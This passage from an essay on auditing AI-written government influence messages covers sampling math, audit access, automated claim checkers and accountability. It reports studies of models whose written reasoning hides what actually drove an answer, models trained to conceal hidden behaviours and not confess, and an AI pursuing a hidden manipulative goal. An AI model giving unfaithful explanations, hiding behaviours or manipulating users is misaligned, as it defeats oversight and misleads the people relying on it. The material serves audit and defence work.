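An auditor who finds a worrying pattern might ask the system why it wrote what it did, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but neither is good evidence of the actual cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer into a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It relied partly on memorised approximate sums, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method that schools teach.

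These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may disclose more. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, so the written steps behind a difficult calculation deserve some weight. But a model can write a short message to a fisherman without much reasoning, so its account of why it chose a drowning story deserves less trust. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

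Training for persuasion could make a model's explanations worse. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model's private reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even though the training had not involved written reasoning. The prosecutor model in the Old Bailey game promised in writing to avoid false claims, then made some anyway. Models can also learn to conceal their behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess.

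An admission is still worth following up, but an auditor should not close an inquiry because the system gives an innocent explanation. A better test is to change one fact and run the system again. The auditor could generate a recipient's message 50 times with the drowned brother in the file and 50 times without him, then compare the number of drowning stories. Barez and colleagues list this type of test among the ways to expose a false rationale. It requires the instructions, the audience data and the exact model version, which is another reason to keep them.

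### How many messages to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of all messages breaks the rules. One random message is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random messages are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has found no violations and wants 95% confidence asks how high *p* could be before such a clean sample became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

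*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A sample of about 3,000 messages with no violations puts the violation rate below 0.1%, whether the campaign sent a hundred thousand messages or a hundred million.

A low overall violation rate can hide harm concentrated in one group. If 2% of recipients are vulnerable and all the violations occur in messages to them, an overall rate of 0.1% means that one in every 20 of those messages contains a violation. The auditor will therefore want a separate guarantee for each group, so a campaign with 20 languages and five audiences would need 100 guarantees.

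| Guarantee | Messages to check |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% overall | 3,000 |
| Below 0.1% in each of 100 groups | 300,000 |
| Below 0.1% in each of 100 groups, with a reviewer who catches 70% of violations | 430,000 |
| Below 1% in each of 100 groups | 30,000 |

The third row follows from the same rule. A reviewer who catches 70% of violations flags a random message with probability 0.7*p*, so *n* has to be 3 / (0.7 × 0.001), or about 4,300 per group. If officials caught only a third of the errors, as doctors did when they checked AI-drafted replies, the figure would be 9,000. Both figures assume that the misses are random. If a reviewer never notices condescending French, a larger sample won't help.

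Violations also cluster within conversations, because a system that has invented a rescue will probably keep defending it. It is therefore safer to sample whole conversations and count those that contain violations. At the reading speed assumed earlier, reading 300,000 full-length conversations would take about 23 people a year, and checking every claim in them would take more than 200 people a year.

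With the minimum sample, even a system well within the limit is also likely to fail the audit. If its true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no violations in 3,000 checks. A single violation raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so an auditor who wants to allow for one needs about 4,700 checks.

Sampling saves little work when messages are so tailored that each group gets only a few hundred. If a campaign splits 20,000 messages evenly among 100 groups, each group gets 200. One violation in 200 is already a rate of 0.5%, so a group's rate can be below 0.1% only if it has no violations. To be 95% sure there are none, the auditor would have to read 190 of the 200. A ministry running such a campaign should either read everything or accept a weaker guarantee for each group.

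Finding a common pattern takes fewer messages than ruling out a rare violation. If 10% of messages to one group and 15% of messages to another appeal to fear, an auditor needs about 700 messages to each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An office that can't review enough messages to rule out rare violations in each of 100 groups could still compare the groups it worries about most.

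### Outputs, logs and model internals

An auditor can do this arithmetic only with access to the messages. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only give a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and details of how the developer built the system and how people use it. A campaign's logs fit best in this last group.

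| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the system can misbehave, with examples | What real recipients got, or how the system acts on inputs nobody tried |
| Logs and instructions | Violation rates, differences between groups, the origin of an error | Messages missing from the log, or behaviour in new situations |
| Model internals | Some hidden tendencies and abilities that ordinary questions miss | What the office did with the model |

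*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and the tests still work after the developer changes the model's design. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. That is correct when the auditor invents the queries. An auditor can avoid the problem by applying the 3/*n* rule to a random sample of messages the system has sent, but the guarantee then covers only the messages the sample was drawn from, not next month's.

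The case for inspecting a model's internals is weaker in practice than in theory. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how often an AI investigator could identify a model's hidden behaviour using different tools. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used only outputs and had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read internals helped with some of the easier targets, but one meant to push the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a better investigator might get more from the internals. Even with the best tool and ten guesses per run, the investigator failed in 42% of runs. A ministry with a limited budget should pay for complete logs before it pays for access to internals.

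Outsiders rarely get even that much. *Access Denied* (2025) cites several studies in which lack of access is the main weakness of algorithm audits.

The value of an audit also depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the first, auditors largely believe what the company tells them and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they gather direct evidence over months and can catch sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud. The third involves years of continuous access and catches most concealment. The fourth would withstand a determined, well-funded cheat, but nobody can do it yet. The rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for the first level to several million dollars a year for the top two.

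The same scale is useful for rating audits of a ministry. If the office under audit chooses which log to hand over, the audit is at the first level no matter how many messages the auditor reads. For example, if the log leaves out the covert accounts, an auditor who finds no problems in a sample of 3,000 messages has learned nothing about those accounts.

### Changing models and secret records

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its system. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to expire when those change. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 12.5 points in accuracy show how much an update can matter. A sampling audit has to restart its count after each update, because 3,000 clean messages from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If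 the supplier updates the model every month, a guarantee for 100 groups takes 300,000 checks a month.

The simplest remedy is to use one version of the system for the whole campaign and have the supplier keep it available to auditors afterwards. The ministry would miss some improvements, possibly including some in honesty, but that seems acceptable for a campaign of a few months.

Suppliers may refuse to show auditors their models for fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways around this, including remote interfaces that run the auditor's tests without releasing the model, secure rooms at the supplier's offices, and contracts with penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into sensitive nuclear facilities. The technical methods are less mature. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that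 protected both sides' secrets, but it covered only small systems that were not in real use. They recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A ministry can avoid most of these disputes by requiring access in the contract.

Classified campaigns are harder to audit. Few people have a security clearance, the right languages and some knowledge of statistics, and the auditor needs all three. Recipients can't help, because asking them about a covert message would expose it. The auditors could give a parliament the numbers without the texts, for instance "no violations in 3,000 random conversations, checked by reviewers who caught 70% of planted errors". Members could then judge the strength of the check, though they would have to trust the auditors about what counted as a violation. Publishing the rules would reduce the need for that trust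 and probably reveal little about the operation.

### An audit that an office could copy

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied which persuasive techniques models use in everyday conversations without being told to persuade. They took 40 posts from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and turned each into an opening question. They then simulated users with 15 styles of response, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and had five models answer them. They ran each combination once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. They generated every turn separately so that telling the simulated user to argue would not make the answering model argue too.

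A checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. With the plain prompt, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. Logical appeal was the most common (68.9%), followed by framing (34.3%). The topic changed the mix of techniques far more than the user's style did. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The instruction to persuade raised the share of replies that used framing by 18.4 percentage points and nearly eliminated replies that invited the user to reflect.

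Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, labelled for comparison, only 63.4% contained a persuasion technique. People used logic much less than the AI did, relied more on negative emotion and personal stories, and were the only ones to make threats.

The list of techniques counts a logical explanation as persuasion, so the finding that practically every AI reply persuades is less alarming than it sounds. Only 58% of the techniques the checker named matched the labels of at least one of two human experts. The checker was less accurate on the human comments than on the AI replies, so part of the gap between people and models may come from its errors.

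The design would still suit a ministry. Running the same system with and without the office's instructions would show what the instructions add, such as more fear or fewer invitations to reflect. Replies that embassy staff wrote in earlier years could serve as the human baseline. The campaign's audience groups would replace the 15 user styles, and real logs would replace the simulated users once the campaign had started. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that their simulated users may resemble people in only some parts of the world, and that their response styles come mainly from research on English conversation in Western communities. The office would therefore have to write new styles for each country and test the checker against native speakers, since AI judges are more reliable in some languages than in others. It would also need a separate check for false claims, because the labels describe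 how a reply persuades, not whether it is true.

### Measuring the effect abroad

None of these audits measured whether anyone changed their mind. Counting the techniques a system uses is a poor substitute. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A plain, friendly system may therefore be much more effective than one that uses a lot of fear.

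To measure the effect of its campaign, the coastguard's ministry would have to withhold messages from a random group of skippers and later ask both them and the recipients what they believe. Crews talk to each other on the docks, so the skippers left out would soon hear the message too. The ministry could withhold it from whole ports instead, but a coast may have only a dozen, and a single storm or botched rescue could obscure the campaign's effect. Skippers who distrust the foreign government are probably the least willing to answer its survey, and the authorities in a hostile country may forbid it.

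Behaviour might be a better measure than answers. The campaign is meant to get foreign boats in trouble to call the ministry's coastguard, so the ministry could count how many do. But such calls are rare and depend mostly on the weather, so it might take years to see a change.

Measuring how much oversight weakens the messages is harder still, because the ministry would have to compare reviewed messages with unreviewed ones. Suppose skippers' answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4.2-point loss seen with the slower, briefer AI in the British experiments, the ministry would need about 800 skippers in each group. Detecting the 0.6-point loss that might remain months later would take about 39,000 in each, which is probably more skippers than the coast has. Until a government runs a large test of this kind, nobody will know whether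 approval ruins campaigns, as an officer might complain, or barely weakens them, as an inspector might reply.

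## Automated checks and limits set in advance

A ministry that cannot read every message can still approve the rules and facts behind them. Officials would decide once what the system may claim, to whom and how, and software would check every message against those decisions before it is sent. Reviewers would see only the messages that the software could not clear. This is the main proposed solution to the dilemma, because the work of approval would grow much more slowly than the number of messages.

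Military influence work already relies partly on advance approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, doctrine that predates LLMs, the Secretary of Defense approves a programme that lists themes to stress and avoid, target audiences, attribution and who may approve products. Commanders then approve each series, a group of messages and actions aimed at one audience for one objective. Letting software make the final decision on each message would be new. In Small Wars Journal, Colonel Wilcox and colleagues propose replacing permissions with limits set beforehand, but they do not specify those limits. Clear rules might help even without the software. Stangle's article for Peraton lists undefined standards among the causes of delay, because they lead reviewers either to check too much or to approve material without enough scrutiny.

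### From an approved claim to a logged decision

The process starts with a library of approved claims. For the coastguard campaign, officials might write 50 entries, each with permitted wording, a source, an expiry date and an owner who keeps it up to date. An invented example is "The coastguard towed 31 foreign boats to port last winter", with the rescue register as its source.

The British government runs a system of this kind, although it informs people at home rather than persuading people abroad. GOV.UK Chat answers questions on subjects such as tax, driving and benefits using only published government pages. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, software first filters out pages likely to contain personal data, and a model trained by Anthropic then receives the question and relevant extracts from the remaining pages. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the science ministry's public record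 of the tool, describes its job as rewording existing content. People asked it more than 15,000 questions between a soft launch in March 2026 and the full launch in May, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, which means about one answer in ten fell short even with approved sources.

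In the second step, the model drafts a message from the relevant entries. Telling it to use only those entries is not enough. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a supplied document. The latest models from four leading companies had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

The software then splits the draft into separate factual claims so it can check each one. *NewsScope* (Pandya, 2026) tested this step on news articles. Human judges found 89.4% of the claims extracted by a small fine-tuned model accurate, and 93.7% of those extracted by GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting can also remove context. "In last month's exercise, our crews reached every boat within an hour" might become "Our crews reached every boat within an hour". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation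 of Factual Claims* (2025) sensibly proposes that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict, as it would in this example.

Next, the software finds the library entry relevant to each claim and decides whether the entry supports it. Finding the right evidence is often the harder part. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they gave models the correct evidence instead of search results. This supports using a library of 50 entries rather than searching the open web, though many of the models tested were old. The system that scored best on biomedical claims, at 0.70, scored only about 0.31 on social media posts about climate, so a ministry should test a checker on its own messages before trusting it.

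Software that uses formal logic can check some numbers more reliably than a language model can. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to test financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Cruder rules can reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. One rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones.

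A model also classifies how the message persuades, much as the strategy auditor did in the Old Bailey game. A ministry might allow stories and comparisons but forbid threats and false urgency. The software then sends the message, holds it for a person or refuses it. Here is how it might treat a reply to the man who wrote that the coastguard turned a boat away in March:

| Claim in the draft | Library entry | Result |
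|---|---|---|
| The coastguard helps boats under any flag | Standing orders | Pass |
| It towed 31 foreign boats to port last winter | Rescue register: 31 | Pass |
| It has never turned a boat away | None | Hold the message |

The reviewer would look up March in the patrol log, correct the third sentence and perhaps add an entry, so that the next person to ask gets an answer at once. Refusal suits rules with no exceptions. For example, the *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) state that the system aims to withhold any answer in which it detects personal data.

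Finally, the software logs the draft, the claims, the matching entries, the scores and the decision. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells their system, stored every intermediate answer and could trace each of 29,320 verdicts to the stage that produced it.

### What the checker's errors cost

Suppose the system writes 100,000 messages and 1% of them, or 1,000, break a rule. The checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

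violations caught = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

good messages flagged = 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

messages to review = 900 + 4,950 = 5,850

violations sent = 1,000 − 900 = 100

People review 5,850 messages instead of 100,000, and 100 violations go out. Checking a short message with two claims takes roughly four minutes, so the review takes 390 hours instead of about 6,700.

The figure of 100 is right only if reviewers stop every violation they see. If they missed two thirds, as the doctors who approved AI-drafted replies did, another 600 violations would go out. Reviewers who know why the software flagged a message should miss fewer. But 85% of the messages in their queue would be false alarms, so they might start approving messages without checking them.

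Many checkers score each message, and the software holds any message that scores above a threshold the ministry chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also holds more good messages. The table assumes that the scores of good and bad messages form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 90% and 5% in the example.

| Violations caught | Good messages flagged | Messages to review | Violations sent |
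|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.85% | About 2,600 | 200 |
| 90% | 5% | 5,850 | 100 |
| 95% | 10% | 10,850 | 50 |
| 99% | 27.4% | About 28,100 | 10 |

Each further violation takes more reviews to stop. Raising the share of violations stopped from 80% to 90% takes about 32 extra reviews per additional violation stopped, from 90% to 95% takes 100, and from 95% to 99% takes more than 400. A ministry could reasonably accept the most extra reviews for claims about deaths at sea and the fewest for the coastguard's telephone number, although a wrong number could also lead to deaths.

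The example favors the checker in two ways. First, the writing model may break rules more often. If it broke a rule in 10% of its drafts, which is within the range of the hallucination rates above, the same checker would miss 1,000 violations and people would have to review 13,500 messages. Second, fact-checkers judge single claims, while most messages contain several. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and these errors are independent, it will hold about 10% of good messages with two claims and 26% of those with six (1 − 0.95⁶).

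### How well current checkers do

Hobbs and Hinson combined three models and tested them on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a source supports a claim. Their system had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, matching the best published result. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The checker in the example would score 92.5%. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to 100,000 single-claim messages, of which 1% are unsupported.

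| Text checked | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Messages to review | Violations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a chain of reasoning | 85.3% | 4.0% | About 4,800 | 147 |
| Summaries of news articles | 57.9% | 5.0% | About 5,500 | 421 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 59.5% | 39.5% | About 39,700 | 405 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 77.2% | 18.1% | About 18,700 | 228 |

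The example therefore resembles one of the system's best results. With its average result, reviewers would have three times as much work and more than twice as many violations would go out. The news figure is rough because that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

A ministry could make checking easier by writing short, plain library entries. The system was somewhat more accurate with sources under 200 words (81%) than with sources of 800 words or more (77%). The ministry could also send messages automatically only when the models agree. When two of the three models were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims.

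Manipulation is harder to detect. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), GPT-4o labelled the persuasion strategies in 300 sentences. It missed a third of the strategies that people found, and people did not see a third of the strategies it reported. It also missed about half of the sentences that highlight harms, the category closest to an appeal to fear. Its labels still matched the majority view of 9 to 11 people 91.75% of the time, because most strategies are absent from most sentences and "no" is usually the right label. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that people judged a GPT-5-mini classifier right about 90% of the time on appeals to authority, commitment and what others do, but that figure does not show how many appeals it missed.

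Detectors work best on techniques that can be recognized from their wording. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports kappa scores for agreement between detectors and people of 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language, 0.45 to 0.52 for appeals to fear and 0.03 to 0.37 for casting doubt. Performance also varies by language. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), the F1 score for name-calling was 0.56 in Bulgarian, 0.37 in Polish and 0.09 in Russian, which had the fewest examples.

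Labels can still be unreliable when several models are used. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that LLM annotators generally agreed with one another less than people did, especially on subjective categories. The study counted a strategy only when all the models reported it. That rule suits research, where doubtful labels add noise, but a ministry that wants to prevent threats should hold a message if any model flags it. For subtler manipulation, these classifiers are good enough to prioritize messages for human review, but not to clear them on their own.

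### Checkers that miss the same things

A second checker helps most when it misses different violations from the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 1%, so 10 of the 1,000 violations get through. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

0.10² + ρ × 0.10 × 0.90

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by having models choose the better of two answers. The average correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. At that level, 60 violations get past both checkers instead of 10. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21, but even that made them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

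The best partner for a strong checker may be a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. By the same reasoning, adjusted for unequal error rates, a strong checker paired with an open model that misses a third of violations would let about 43 violations through, fewer than two strong checkers would. However, the open model would probably flag many more good messages, and the correlations might differ between detecting rule violations and choosing between answers.

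Buying the second checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation between errors was almost the same within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42). Choosing a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, tended to be wrong on the same cases.

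Those studies compare judges with other judges, but a ministry also has to worry about a checker that shares the writer's mistakes. If both models have learned the same false claim, the checker will accept it when the writer includes it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and warns that judges may favour models like themselves. An approved library reduces this risk because the checker has to compare the claim with a written entry and relies less on what it learned in training.

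### Whether a message can persuade its checker

Text that persuades people may also persuade the model that checks it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. On average, adding an ordinary, plausible explanation shifted their judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A ministry's messages are full of plausible explanations, so they might sway the model checking them even if nobody intended that.

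Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study models that decide difficult legal cases after reading arguments from both sides. They point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They also cite evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

Checking a fact is easier than judging a message because the software can show the model only the extracted claim and the library entry, without the argument. To classify strategies, the model has to read the whole message, which is another reason to distrust a clean result from that check.

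### A warden on the recipient's side

The checks described so far depend on a sender who wants honest messages. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a protection for the recipient instead. Its "warden" is a second model that follows a person's conversation with an AI and privately advises the person when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block or change messages, or see the other model's private reasoning.

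The 120 participants, recruited online, each made decisions in four scenarios with an AI's help. They chose whom to hire, what file access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two scenarios, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two it was honest. Only some participants had a warden. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

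The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the success rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point reduction for hiring could be due to chance. Giving the manipulative AI a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge did not measurably help it, though the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

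The warden also made people warier of honest advice, and the honest AI's success rate fell by 8.6 points. If 10 of every 100 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions and cause about 7.7. If both errors matter equally, it does more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of conversations are manipulative. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because people who refused an honest request for file access usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading particular files.

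Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with LLMs in place of the human participants. In the main comparison, wardens reduced the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3% and the honest AI's by 14.8 points. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced the manipulative AI's success rate to 13.5%, close to the 10.8% achieved with a warden as capable as the manipulator. If people respond as the simulated participants did, a small model on a phone could be enough to protect them.

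None of the four scenarios tested with people involved a foreign government, so we can only guess that wardens would work against influence messages. A fisherman would also need a warden he could trust. His own government might supply one that labels every foreign message as manipulation, and the 8.6-point loss suggests that this would hurt even honest messages. The sender could also run a warden as an extra check. In the simulations, wardens issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings in manipulative conversations as in honest ones, so their warnings could help reviewers choose what to review but are too imprecise for blocking messages.

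### Limits that do not depend on a checker

Some limits work even when the checker fails. A ministry could sort its messages into risk tiers before the campaign starts, for example like this:

| Tier | Coastguard example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | How to call for help | Software checks and sends |
| Sensitive | Deaths at sea, boats turned away | A person approves each message |
| Barred | The disputed fishing boundary, messages to children | The system sends nothing |

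The nearest thing to such rules in force is the US Department of Defense instruction *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers public affairs, including communication with international audiences, but not MISO. It sorts content into three levels, from national security down to routine, templated announcements. The duty to tell readers about the use of AI is the same at every level and depends on whether AI created the central content or only edited it. Staff must test a tool before using it, monitor it afterwards and verify what it writes before release. The last requirement rules out sending messages that no person has reviewed, which would be the main saving from automated checks.

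For offensive information operations, Yayboke proposes that the United States not use AI tools on its own public, and that AI-enabled content never encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians. People would also have control at several points. The ban on domestic use is easier to apply to direct messages than to public posts, which anyone in the United States can read.

The cap on volume should depend on how many flagged messages the reviewers can check. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flagged messages, at four minutes per message, can check 900 a day. If the checker flags 5.85% of messages, the system can write about 15,400 a day. With the average error rates on LLM-AggreFact, it can write only about 4,800. Without a cap, the queue would grow and the office would be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging. An hourly cap also limits how far a mistake can spread. If an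 error takes two hours to notice, a system that sends 10,000 messages an hour may repeat it 20,000 times, but a cap of 500 an hour would limit that to 1,000.

Approved claims should also expire. "A patrol boat is on duty every night" stops being true when the boat goes in for repairs. GOV.UK Chat deals with this by continuously refreshing its pages. DoD requires a review of certain additional guidance at least once a year, which may be enough for a policy but is far too infrequent for a patrol schedule.

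One named person should be able to stop the whole campaign immediately, without asking anyone. The Pentagon's head of public affairs can prohibit a particular use of AI, but has to consult other parts of the department first, so this power can't serve as an emergency stop. An automatic pause could cover the hours when the named person is asleep. If the checker normally flags about 58 messages in every 1,000, then 90 flags in a batch of 1,000 are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the software could stop sending until someone has checked the batch. Restarting should be harder than stopping, perhaps requiring a written explanation of what went wrong.

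### True claims that mislead

A deceptive campaign could pass every check described so far. *SoK* acknowledges that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than it supports. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites research that derived misinformation from real news by leaving out information step by step. If the coastguard's library contained the 31 tows but nothing about the boat turned away in March, every message could be accurate while the campaign as a whole gave a false impression. The same problem remained when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments.

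A ministry could link entries so that one can't appear without the other. For instance, software could easily require any message that gives the number of boats towed to include the number turned away. The ministry could also measure completeness separately from accuracy. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team behind that tool does this. But the officials who choose the entries also choose the links, and those who want to mislead will leave the links out. A local test panel is a better safeguard because it can reveal what people conclude from the messages. If most members believe after reading them that the coastguard has never turned a boat away, the library needs another entry.

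Some practitioners will have the opposite worry, that fixed claims make live conversation too stiff to persuade anyone. Some evidence supports them, since the AI in the British experiments was more persuasive when it made more claims. A library of 50 entries could supply the 12 claims that the slower AI made per conversation, but the entries might not answer the questions people ask, such as a fisherman's five questions about March.

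No experiments seem to have measured how much persuasive effect an AI loses when it may use only approved claims. The loss might be modest, because cutting about a third of the claims in the *Just the Facts* experiments did not detectably reduce persuasion. People also seem to tolerate a restricted system when they want information. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* reports a survey in which 73% of the app's users called the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

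The ministry can limit the damage by restricting only the facts the system can state, so that it can still adapt its wording to a man's tone and circumstances. In the first week, the system would probably have to hold many replies because the library had no answer. Officials could learn from each held reply what people wanted to know, and add an entry if the patrol logs supported one. Otherwise, the honest reply would be that the ministry doesn't know.

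## Who answers for the message inside a government

Even with a library of approved claims and an automated checker, some false messages will go out. Suppose the coastguard's system tells a skipper that a rescue boat will reach him within an hour, wherever he is. No approved claim supports this, but the checker misses it, and a press officer clears the message along with 199 others that hour. A month later the skipper's boat takes on water. He waits for the coastguard instead of radioing the fishing boats nearby, and one of his crew drowns. The dead man's family, his government and the ministry's own parliament will ask who is responsible.

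### Approving, explaining and bearing the consequences

"Accountability" can mean that a named person approved the message, that somebody can explain why the system wrote it and why nobody stopped it, or that somebody bears the consequences, such as losing a job or paying compensation. A press officer who wrote a false leaflet by hand had approved it, could explain it and would probably bear the consequences. With an AI system, these roles can fall to different people.

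| Person | Approved the message? | Could explain it? | Likely consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press officer on shift | Yes, among 200 in an hour | No | Reprimand or dismissal |
| Official who approved the claim library | Approved the rules, not the message | Could explain what the system was allowed to claim | Probably none |
| Contractor's engineer | No | Partly, from the logs | None, unless the contract provides for them |
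| Minister | No | No | Questions in parliament, perhaps resignation |

The entries are guesses about an invented case, but a ministry in this position could truthfully say that a named official had approved the message, even though that official had no idea why the system wrote it. Naming an approver takes one field in the log, while explaining the message requires complete records. Consequences depend on contracts, employment rules and the law, and a family like the dead man's can rarely sue a foreign government.

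### Three theories and one false message

Philosophers and social scientists had described most of this problem before anyone used LLMs for influence work. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine that learns will do, so it would be unfair to blame either, and that society must therefore give up these machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

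Nobody at the ministry chose the words "within an hour" or could have predicted them, but officials could have predicted that some messages would be false. In the earlier example of a checker that catches 90% of violations, about 100 of every 100,000 messages still break a rule. An official who knows that figure and sends 100,000 messages has accepted about 100 violations, even without knowing which messages will contain them. Similarly, a ferry company that skips maintenance is responsible for the accident that follows, even if it could not have predicted on which crossing it would happen. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias thought, at least for an office that has measured its error rate.

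Some of the gap remains, because accepting a risk of false messages is not the same as lying. A government could use a system it knows exaggerates, benefit from the exaggerations and admit only to carelessness. That excuse gets weaker if the office has measured how often its system invents promises and keeps sending its messages anyway. This gives the office a reason not to measure, so somebody outside it should make measurement compulsory.

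In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that someone is blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented. Elish argued that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

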